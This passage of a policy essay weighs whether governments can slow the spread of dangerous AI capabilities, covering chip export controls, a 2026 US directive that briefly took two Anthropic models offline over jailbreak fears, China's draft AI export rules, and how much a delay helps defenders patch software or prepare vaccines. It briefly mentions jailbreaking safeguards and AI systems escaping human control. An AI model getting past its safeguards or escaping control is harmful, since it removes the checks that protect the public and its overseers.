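Agreement between states may be the hardest property to reproduce. Koonin points out that countries could give up nuclear weapons without giving up better medicine and higher crop yields, which they might lose by restricting AI. This applies much more to broad limits on AI development than to a ban on models that help design biological weapons, and Koonin himself favours agreements on narrow subjects of that kind. In the 1970s, genetic engineers paused some risky experiments without a treaty, and Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere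 complied. But they were a small community that broadly agreed on the dangers. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of those who had signed the call ignored it.

### Decades for nuclear weapons, months for AI

Defenders of restriction can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Nuclear controls leaked and several governments cheated, yet far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. If AI controls could delay the spread of a dangerous model by decades, their eventual failure would hardly matter.

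Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI controls would not last nearly as long. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They also note that AI controls would have to become stricter as capabilities advanced, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear system every few years. They consider nonproliferation brittle because one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it.

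The contrast between decades and months is a little unfair because it compares a mature system of control with almost none. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, from 1945 to 1949, and the treaty came 19 years after that. Four years is still 6 to 16 times the lag of three to eight months that most tests of open-weight models show, but stricter enforcement against distillation and chip smuggling might reduce the difference by lengthening the AI lag to a year or two.

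It is much harder to see how AI controls could last for decades. Nuclear control lasted because every new weapons programme had to obtain the same scarce material, and the amount needed did not keep falling. For AI controls to last as long, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model would have to stop falling, or governments would have to keep extending their controls to smaller buyers, as in Toner's thought experiment. Governments would also have to prevent every developer with such a model from publishing it.

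## What governments can enforce: chips, access and model exports

In 2026 the United States and China both tried to control who could obtain advanced AI. The American government restricted chip rentals abroad and, for 18 days, foreigners' use of two closed models. China drafted export rules for model weights. These attempts are the best evidence so far on premise (4), that rules strong enough to stop a dangerous capability from spreading are unworkable or intolerable.

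### The case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case that such rules can work. They want to keep advanced AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states, but do not expect to keep it from China or Russia. They argue that every major power wants to keep dangerous AI from these groups and states, just as it wants to keep uranium from them. Their plan has three parts.

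The first pillar, compute security, means knowing where the advanced chips are. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and satellite pictures would reveal undeclared sites. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points. That is usually enough to tell which country it is in, and it could switch itself off in the wrong one. It could also need a new digital permit at intervals, or connect only to chips on an approved list, so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues think that updates to the chips' built-in software could add most of these functions, which they expect to reduce smuggling but not end it.

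The second pillar, information security, protects weights and research ideas from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model out of conviction. They think keeping out the best intelligence services is implausible, and that trying would do damage because companies would lose their Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about the publication of weights than about theft by a superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make a biological weapon. They therefore suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

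The third pillar, AI security, consists of safeguards on closed models. Developers would train models to refuse, scan requests and answers for signs of weapons work, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to such subjects. They would also check who their customers are, so that a virologist could get help that a new anonymous account could not. Government experts would test the safeguards. If someone still used a model to cause great harm, the law would presume its developer partly responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing developers because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

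This plan is more modest than the version of nonproliferation that critics usually attack. It tolerates some smuggling and state espionage, and it leaves most open-weight models alone. But its parts depend on each other more than describing them as successive layers suggests. Once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, neither safeguards nor chip controls do much to prevent its misuse. The plan's success therefore depends on the agreement on publication, which is the only part the United States cannot put in place by itself.

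Hendrycks and colleagues support their emphasis on chips with a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that chips determine who leads, but weaker evidence that they determine who can reach a fixed level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

### What chip controls have achieved

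The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls applied to the physical chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

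Smuggling gives Chinese companies an unknown number of additional chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that some of Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. These chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. His claim comes from a social media post and deserves caution, but it is consistent with the White House's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on barred chips.

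On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring chip suppliers to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 chips of a more advanced kind. Data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers, and those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries.

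The limit is a real obstacle to building a frontier model on rented chips, but only a minor one to reproducing last year's models. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that, so a Chinese developer that rented all 750 would get roughly 3 × 10^17 calculations a second. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. The developer could do that many in a little over seven months without anyone needing a licence, but a training run of 10^26 calculations would take more than ten years.

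ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that as of 20 October no released Chinese model was estimated to have taken 10^26 calculations to train, and that the largest had taken about 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which is more than a year old, is three times as high. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are still short of compute, and links this to their preference for very large models that use only a small part of the network for each query. Export controls are probably one reason for the shortage, but China's limited chip production is another, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

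Yet the same developers have stayed within about eight months of the frontier on most tests. Perhaps they would have caught up with enough chips, in which case the controls have already delayed them by several months. There is reason to be satisfied with the controls if the goal is to keep the United States ahead, but they have done much less to stop any particular capability from spreading.

Chip controls also cause diplomatic problems. VOA reports that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips like uranium, China will come to do the same. That is plausible if the aim is to deny chips to terrorists, but less so while the controls mainly target China.

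### The directive of 12 June

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are closed models with the same underlying abilities. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected users and released Fable 5, which has more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either. This applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

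The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get past their safeguards with cleverly written requests. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

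The episode clearly shows that a government can enforce a restriction on a closed model. One letter to one company made two of the world's most capable models unavailable to everyone within hours. No government could do the same to an open model such as GLM-5.3.

But a restriction based on nationality was poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users, many potential attackers would still have had access. The restriction shut out everyone only because the company could not tell which users were foreign. If Anthropic had already been running the customer checks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, the government could have asked it to cut off unverified accounts and leave hospitals and software companies connected.

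The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical knowledge that pass to a foreigner. Someone who uses a closed model never receives the weights, and lawyers dispute whether such use counts as an "export" of the model. American law has long treated disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which supports the government's reading. But supporters of tighter controls have themselves assumed that the present rules do not cover remote use. According to Tang, the congressman Michael Lawler introduced a bill on remote access to chips because controls on physical exports did not reach it. The House passed the bill in January 2026. The November rule on data centres avoids the problem by requiring a licence for the chips, which do cross a border, rather than for customers' use of them.

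Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what authority it was relying on. In the letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) released, they accepted that the security concern may have been real but objected that nobody outside the negotiations knew the standard for imposing or lifting the restriction. They asked which agencies decide, how a company can appeal, and how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. They also pointed out that the president's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, provides only for voluntary review before release.

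The senators worried mainly that companies that have built their work around an American model may switch to a Chinese one if they fear losing access overnight. They observed that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the suspension. That is weak evidence that customers moved, since it reflects what investors expected in a single month. If customers do move to open-weight models, the restriction works against its purpose, because no developer can see what they are doing. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, treats the episode as further proof that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying its best models to others, but eighteen days is too short a time to prove that either way.

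### Banning Chinese models from American companies

After Kimi K3 was released in July, officials turned their attention to open-weight models, which they could not switch off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". He also said that sanctions were "on the table", according to another Lawfare article. One reported idea was to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry responded with its letter of 24 July opposing broad restrictions. By Lawfare's count, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it.

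In the statement Anthropic published a few days later, Amodei dismissed the ban, arguing that people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal gang would keep its copy of Kimi K3 even if law-abiding banks deleted theirs. Amodei added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Truth on the Market agrees that the more plausible case against Chinese models is about trade. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for distillation.

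The one way a ban might affect misuse is by giving the United States something to bargain with. Singh cites a source at a leading Chinese laboratory who told Nikkei Asia that developers there were worried about losing access to the American market. The United States could, for example, admit only models that had passed tests for biological and hacking risks, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to remove dangerous abilities before publication. None of the officials' remarks suggest they had this in mind.

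Amodei proposed three other measures. Two of them are to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China while cracking down on smuggling, and to deter large-scale distillation. Both mainly address what he calls his primary concern, that an authoritarian government might build better models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He points out that this danger has nothing to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. The two measures help against misuse indirectly, by slowing the training of models that American law can't reach.

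Amodei's third measure would address misuse directly by requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological and control risks before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Tests suit a fixed capability better than any control on chips does, because they measure what a model can do rather than who made it or how much compute it took. But a test has no effect unless somebody can forbid the release of a model that fails. In China only the Chinese government can do that, and his first measure is the one most likely to antagonise it.

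Amodei also disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He suspects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence takes years to produce. Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from rules that require developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

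### China's draft export catalogue

"China will release it anyway" is probably the most common argument for premise (2), and until October 2026 nothing in Chinese export law contradicted it. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (Announcement No. 48). According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), China would prohibit the export of six of the AI items and require a licence for the other 17.

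Exporting a large model's weights, source code or architecture would require a licence if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranked among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export. ChinaTalk checked existing models against these conditions. No Chinese model met the training threshold, but four met the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking condition is vague because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and lets a model qualify on any of several measures, including how many people use it.

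The size condition would miss some of the models that matter most for misuse. According to ChinaTalk, no model from Z.ai or DeepSeek has two trillion parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose skill at building exploits alarmed Anthropic, would therefore fall under the licensing rule only if it counted as a world leader or met a separate item on using AI to find software flaws. A developer can also build a model just below the limit.

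For open-weight models, the draft's exceptions matter more than its thresholds. The draft exempts any AI technology already in the public domain, such as through open-source release. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) report that the ministry assured companies they could in effect export as soon as they had filed. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, published in the state-run Global Times, defends the draft partly by arguing that it leaves open-source work alone.

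The ministry also said that letting foreigners use a restricted model through a service or an app would not count as exporting it, but installing the model on computers abroad would. American lawyers had disagreed on this point in June. The American approach is nearly the reverse, since the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two closed models but did not control published weights.

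The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters of a listed technology must first register the transaction, and the rule also applies to exports already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note by an American law firm, lists the covered transactions as the sale of the technology to a foreign owner, permission for foreigners to use it and a change of control to a foreign entity. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not say that the ministry can refuse it. The firm also warns that companies cannot yet rely on the promised automatic licences, which depend on the final text.

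It is unclear whether a developer has to register before posting weights for anyone to download. An open licence permits foreigners to use the model, and ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal. ChinaTalk points out that the delay gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect, because anything already public by then will be exempt.

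As it stands, the draft does not stop Chinese companies from publishing powerful models, but it does weaken the argument from China. If open-sourcing a restricted model needs a licence, even an automatic one, the Chinese government has accepted that first publication is an export and has built a procedure for approving it. To block a particular model, it would only have to make an exception to automatic approval. The government has also shown that it can make AI companies comply. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, and according to ChinaTalk, the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

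The government's motives are mixed. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets. But the draft would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and disguising malicious code, and automatic licences, which apply only to restricted items, would not cover it. Xie and Huang quote the ministry's spokesman as saying that such technology could endanger "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained it, and that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped for that kind of shared interest. The prohibition's effect depends on whether officials would apply it to a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware, or only to software made for the purpose. If they applied it to both, China could block the release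 of the next model like GLM-5.3. It would then be wrong to treat the release of Chinese models as inevitable, though a later government could reverse the policy and developers in other countries could still publish their own models.

### What a complete ban would have to police

An agreement between two governments could cover nearly everyone who can train a frontier model today, but a permanent ban on a fixed capability would have to cover many more people each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 calculations to train now, and this number falls sixfold each year. The table shows how long training would take on 750 H100 chips, the limit in the American rule, and on eight chips, the number Toner imagines in a basement. As before, the chips are assumed to run at 40% of their full speed.

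| Years from now | Calculations needed | Time on 750 chips | Time on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11 years | 990 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months | 165 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months | 28 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 3 days | 9 months |

At first, a government has to watch only companies with many thousands of chips. After two years, a developer could train the model on chips that a data centre is allowed to rent out without a licence. After four, the ban would have to cover anyone who owned a small rack of servers. The figures somewhat overstate how easily someone could train the model in a basement, because eight chips may not have enough memory to train a large model efficiently and the owner would also need data and skill. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would take six and a half years to reach the last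 row.

Controlling who trains models would not be enough either. Once any developer had published a model's weights, the authorities would have to remove them from hosting sites, search private computers for copies and punish people who passed them on. They would also have to stop people from fine-tuning harmless models into dangerous ones. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that even export controls on open models would destroy open access, because a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one. It also argues that such controls would do little about misuse within the country that imposed them.

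A temporary rule could instead apply only to the first publication of models that fail a test for biological risk. It would bind perhaps a dozen companies, would not affect users of other models and would need no searches of anyone's computer. But it would stop working once many more organisations could train such a model. Premise (4) holds for the permanent ban but looks wrong for this rule.

### Free speech and model weights

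In the United States, even a narrow rule on publication might fail in court. When the government required a licence to publish encryption software in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech. The court later withdrew the decision to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a firm precedent.

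Weights are a harder case than source code, because a programmer can learn a method by reading code, but nobody can understand what billions of numbers express by reading them. The government could argue that weights are more like a machine part than a text. A developer could respond that researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise them, and that a model's whole function is to produce language. It is unclear which side would win.

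The form of the law would matter as well. American courts are most suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone publishes, such as a mandatory safety test that could block a release. They are more tolerant of laws that punish people afterwards for knowingly helping a criminal, such as the 1999 law on bomb-making instructions, but punishment comes too late if nobody can undo the release. The liability rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose lies in between, because it would let a company publish and then make it pay for the damage. Liability is a limited deterrent for a company that might cause a catastrophe, since the damage could far exceed everything the company owns.

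A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models could also conflict with Americans' constitutional right to receive foreign publications. Americans have this right even though Moonshot, in Beijing, has no constitutional rights that an American court could protect. The Supreme Court upheld that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It is again uncertain whether model weights are enough like a publication for the right to cover them.

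### From one control to the next

Toner's prediction that controls will grow more intrusive as they become less effective already describes part of American policy. In 2022 the government controlled the sale of chips. When Chinese companies rented chips instead, it extended the controls to data centres in other countries and required them to investigate who owns their customers. According to The Vanguard USA, it may now also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Each step responded to a real loophole. The remaining proposals, such as chips that report their location and shut down without a valid permit, would let the authorities keep some control over equipment after it is sold. That may be acceptable in a large data centre, but if the dangerous models ran on gaming cards, the same reasoning would apply to home computers.

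The government has also twice given up controls on models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the export of some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The June directive lasted 18 days. Both times the government kept and extended its controls on chips, which are easier to defend in court and burden American users much less.

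## What a delay is worth to defenders

Most restrictions that governments and companies have tried on AI models would delay the spread of a given capability by months or, at best, a few years. A delay that short can be useful if defenders can finish something important in that time. People who call restriction hopeless often assume that it is pointless unless it lasts.

### The adaptation buffer

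Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the gap in hacking ability as "preparation time" for defenders. Much of the preparation needs no AI. Toner's examples include teaching critical infrastructure operators what attacks to expect and stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic.

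Restrictions are meant to lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability. Toner favours mild forms of delay, such as the present pattern in which developers keep frontier models closed and open equivalents follow after a lag. The buffer also gets longer if people see the capability coming sooner, so she values uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its models help people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

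She objects to indefinite nonproliferation because it grows more invasive with time, but this objection applies much less to a short delay aimed at one capability. The benefit of a delay also stops growing once defences are in place.

Advocates and critics of nonproliferation are closer on short delays than their public arguments suggest. Toner finds that many advocates want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American frontier models, and give defenders a head start. They often worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse, and they expect such fast progress that any restriction would matter only briefly. She thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are an exception and do want indefinite restriction. Among the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor allow in their Knight Institute essay that testing models before release could, if done well,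 give defenders more time.

### A simple model

Suppose a defence takes A months to put in place, work on it begins F months before the capability appears at the frontier, and the capability becomes widely available L months after it appears. The exposed period, in which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready, is

E = A − F − L

or zero if the result is negative. If the defence takes 12 months, work begins on the day the capability appears, and the capability spreads after 5 months, the exposed period is 12 − 0 − 5 = 7 months. A restriction that delays the spread by three months cuts it to 4. So does a forecast that lets defenders start three months sooner, and a forecast doesn't require anyone to control who has the model.

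A delay doesn't help defenders if their defence would be ready without it. If the defence takes four months to prepare and the capability would spread after five, further delay inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone.

Delay is also worth nothing as preparation time if nobody uses it. Suppose defenders don't start until the capability has spread, L months after it appeared. Then F = −L, and the exposed period is A − (−L) − L = A. Defenders still face the full 12 months afterwards, however long the restriction lasts. The restriction has postponed the attacks, which may have some value in itself, but it has not made them less likely to succeed.

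In the model, a defence is absent until the day it is complete, but most defences spread gradually. Suppose 1,200 hospitals adopt the rule that a second employee must approve any change to a worker's bank details, at a steady rate of 100 a month. If fraudsters get a good enough AI model after five months, 700 hospitals are still unprotected, and their exposure adds up to 2,450 hospital-months before the last one adopts the rule. If fraudsters get the AI model after eight months, 400 hospitals are unprotected and the total is 800 hospital-months. The three-month delay removes about two-thirds of the exposure. The benefit is smaller if fraudsters can easily find the hospitals without the rule, because they will concentrate on those.

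### How long defences take

A programmer can often fix a single software flaw quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, reports that serious flaws found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. But that average presumably covers only flaws already fixed. By 22 May, about six and a half weeks after the programme began, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. At that pace, patching all 530 would take about ten months. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and thought its count missed some patches already released. It also said that maintainers were overloaded.

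The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not release in detail.

A patch protects nobody until users install it, so developers customarily keep the details of a flaw private for about 45 days after releasing the patch. That interval may now be too long. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to build an attack on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Once a model like this is freely available, defenders have to get each published fix installed within days, before attackers can exploit the flaw.

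Old equipment takes far longer to secure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that software in critical infrastructure sometimes goes unpatched for years or decades, because the system can't stop running, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Replacing the equipment is slow too. Visa announced in August 2011 that American shops without chip-card readers would have to pay for some card fraud from October 2015. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, had until 2017, and Visa later extended their deadline to April 2021, nearly ten years after the announcement.

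The fastest vaccine on record took most of a year to develop. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial in December. That speed depended on years of earlier work on related viruses. An early forecast is also less useful for vaccines than for software, because defenders can know that AI will soon help people make pathogens without knowing which pathogen they will choose. Before an attack, governments can only prepare in general ways. Toner, who stresses that she is no expert in biosecurity, suggests infrastructure for quickly scaling up production of a vaccine or treatment, and drugs that work against many viruses.

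Rules also take time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Its main requirement was due to take effect 18 months later, in April 2025, and only for buyers with federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A law that covered every buyer would probably have taken longer.

The table shows the exposed period for each defence if work begins when the capability appears. In most tests, open-weight models lag by three to eight months, and strict enforcement against distillation might extend that lag to about two years.

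| Defence | Months needed (A) | Exposed if L = 4 | Exposed if L = 8 | Exposed if L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one serious software flaw | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patches for all 530 reported flaws | about 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Vaccine against a known virus | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Screening rule for DNA orders | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| New card readers in petrol pumps | 116 | 112 | 108 | 92 |

A single patch doesn't need any extra delay. A longer delay makes the most difference to defences that take about one to two years, since it can remove the exposed period entirely. For the slowest defences, each extra month of delay still removes a month of exposure, but this may do little to prevent a catastrophe. If the chance of a disastrous attack is 1% in every exposed month, cutting the exposed period from 7 months to 4 lowers the total risk from 6.8% to 3.9%. Cutting it from 112 months to 109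 lowers the risk only from 67.6% to 66.6%, because an attack will probably happen in one of the remaining months.

Old equipment may therefore need to be protected in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet, which is faster than replacing it. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic itself expects securing critical infrastructure to take years, while frontier AI advances over months. The paper predicts that restricting Mythos Preview will give well-resourced defenders a temporary advantage but won't solve the underlying problem of diffusion.

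### The buffer that ended in August

The buffer for Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits lasted a little under five months, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for the last two weeks of that period to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, while giving selected security partners access. An average patch takes about two weeks, so the partners could get some flaws fixed, but the delay was too short for any slower defence.

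It is hard to tell how much harm the five-month delay prevented. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start, since GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months finding and fixing flaws, so the apparent lack of harm in September doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally harmless.

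October was less quiet, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes so many critical flaws disclosed in widely used software that the month became known as "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures don't settle the question either, because a disclosed flaw is one that somebody has reported and can fix, and he does not show that attackers using GLM-5.3 caused the month's break-ins.

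Defenders could have had a longer buffer if they had acted on forecasts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. A more direct sign came in the summer of 2024, when an AI agent in a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA found and patched a flaw in a common database program without human help.

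A forecast of programming scores is a useful warning, because hacking ability tends to come with programming ability. But it does not show when a model will start to build complete attacks, and AISI considered the advance in April one of the largest it had seen. F also counts only from the day someone starts work. A good forecast in early 2025 could have given defenders over a year to prepare. But programmers could not patch a flaw until someone had found it, and the reports from Mythos Preview overwhelmed maintainers.

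### Several threats at once

Toner's main worry about her strategy is that AI may advance so fast that several dangers arrive within a few years. An article in Lawfare predicts that the danger from hacking will be followed by danger from biological and chemical weapons, because the leading companies are trying hard to make their models better at biological research.

Suppose one government office handles the response to each new danger, each response takes 12 months, and a new danger appears every six months. The lag is five months each time. The first danger has an exposed period of seven months. The office can't start on the second until it has finished the first, so the second's exposed period is 13 months, and the third's is 19. Adding three months to the lag shortens each exposed period by three months, but the backlog keeps growing.

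Programmers can patch browsers while officials stockpile masks. A shortage of legislators' attention and public money is more likely to slow both. If so, governments will gain more from adding staff and starting early than from any delay they could realistically enforce.

### When released models improve

The model also assumes that defenders know when the capability has spread, but they may not, because people can improve an AI model after its weights become public. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that AI systems can keep becoming more capable after they leak, which makes letting them spread more dangerous.

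Such an improvement can be large. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so another group with the same skill, training tasks and computing power could have made the improvement privately, and defenders would have had no warning from a public release.

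Better scaffolding may have shortened the buffer in a similar way. The R Street Institute, which opposes restricting open models, says in *Model Panic* that the security companies Vidoc and Aisle used older open-weight models to get results comparable to Mythos Preview's within weeks of its announcement. The claim doesn't fit every part of an attack, since Kimi K3 still failed at the most severe attacks on ExploitBench in July. The ability to find flaws may have spread within weeks, while the ability to exploit difficult ones took until August.

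The measured lag is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how long defenders have. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by retesting old open models with each new scaffold or training method, instead of testing them only on release.

### Complacency

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that countries which rely on nonproliferation will neglect their other defences, so the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". They say this might happen because restricting a few companies takes only a decision by the president and puts the burden on the businesses that created the risk. Building defences, by contrast, takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government often manages badly.

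A three-month restriction leaves people worse off if it leads them to start their defences four months later. Nobody has measured whether restrictions delay defensive work in this way. Anthropic's partners began searching for flaws as soon as they had the model. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that faster discovery has not led to faster repair, so even active defenders may waste part of the delay. A restriction with a fixed end date would at least make it harder to mistake the delay for a permanent solution.

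### Keeping the best tools from defenders

A restriction can also lengthen A, because it keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers gained a near-frontier open model just as defenders were denied the best closed one. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the access restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. Hugging Face had a related problem in July, when safeguards on closed models stopped it from using them to investigate a break-in.

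A restriction still helps if it delays attackers by more than it delays defenders. Gated access is meant to do this by letting defenders use the model first. Anthropic had about 50 partners in May, and many of them are responsible for software that millions of people use, so their repairs protect others too. But a school or small hospital gains little from a patch to someone else's product if its own network is badly configured, and Narayanan and Kapoor name such institutions among those most at risk.

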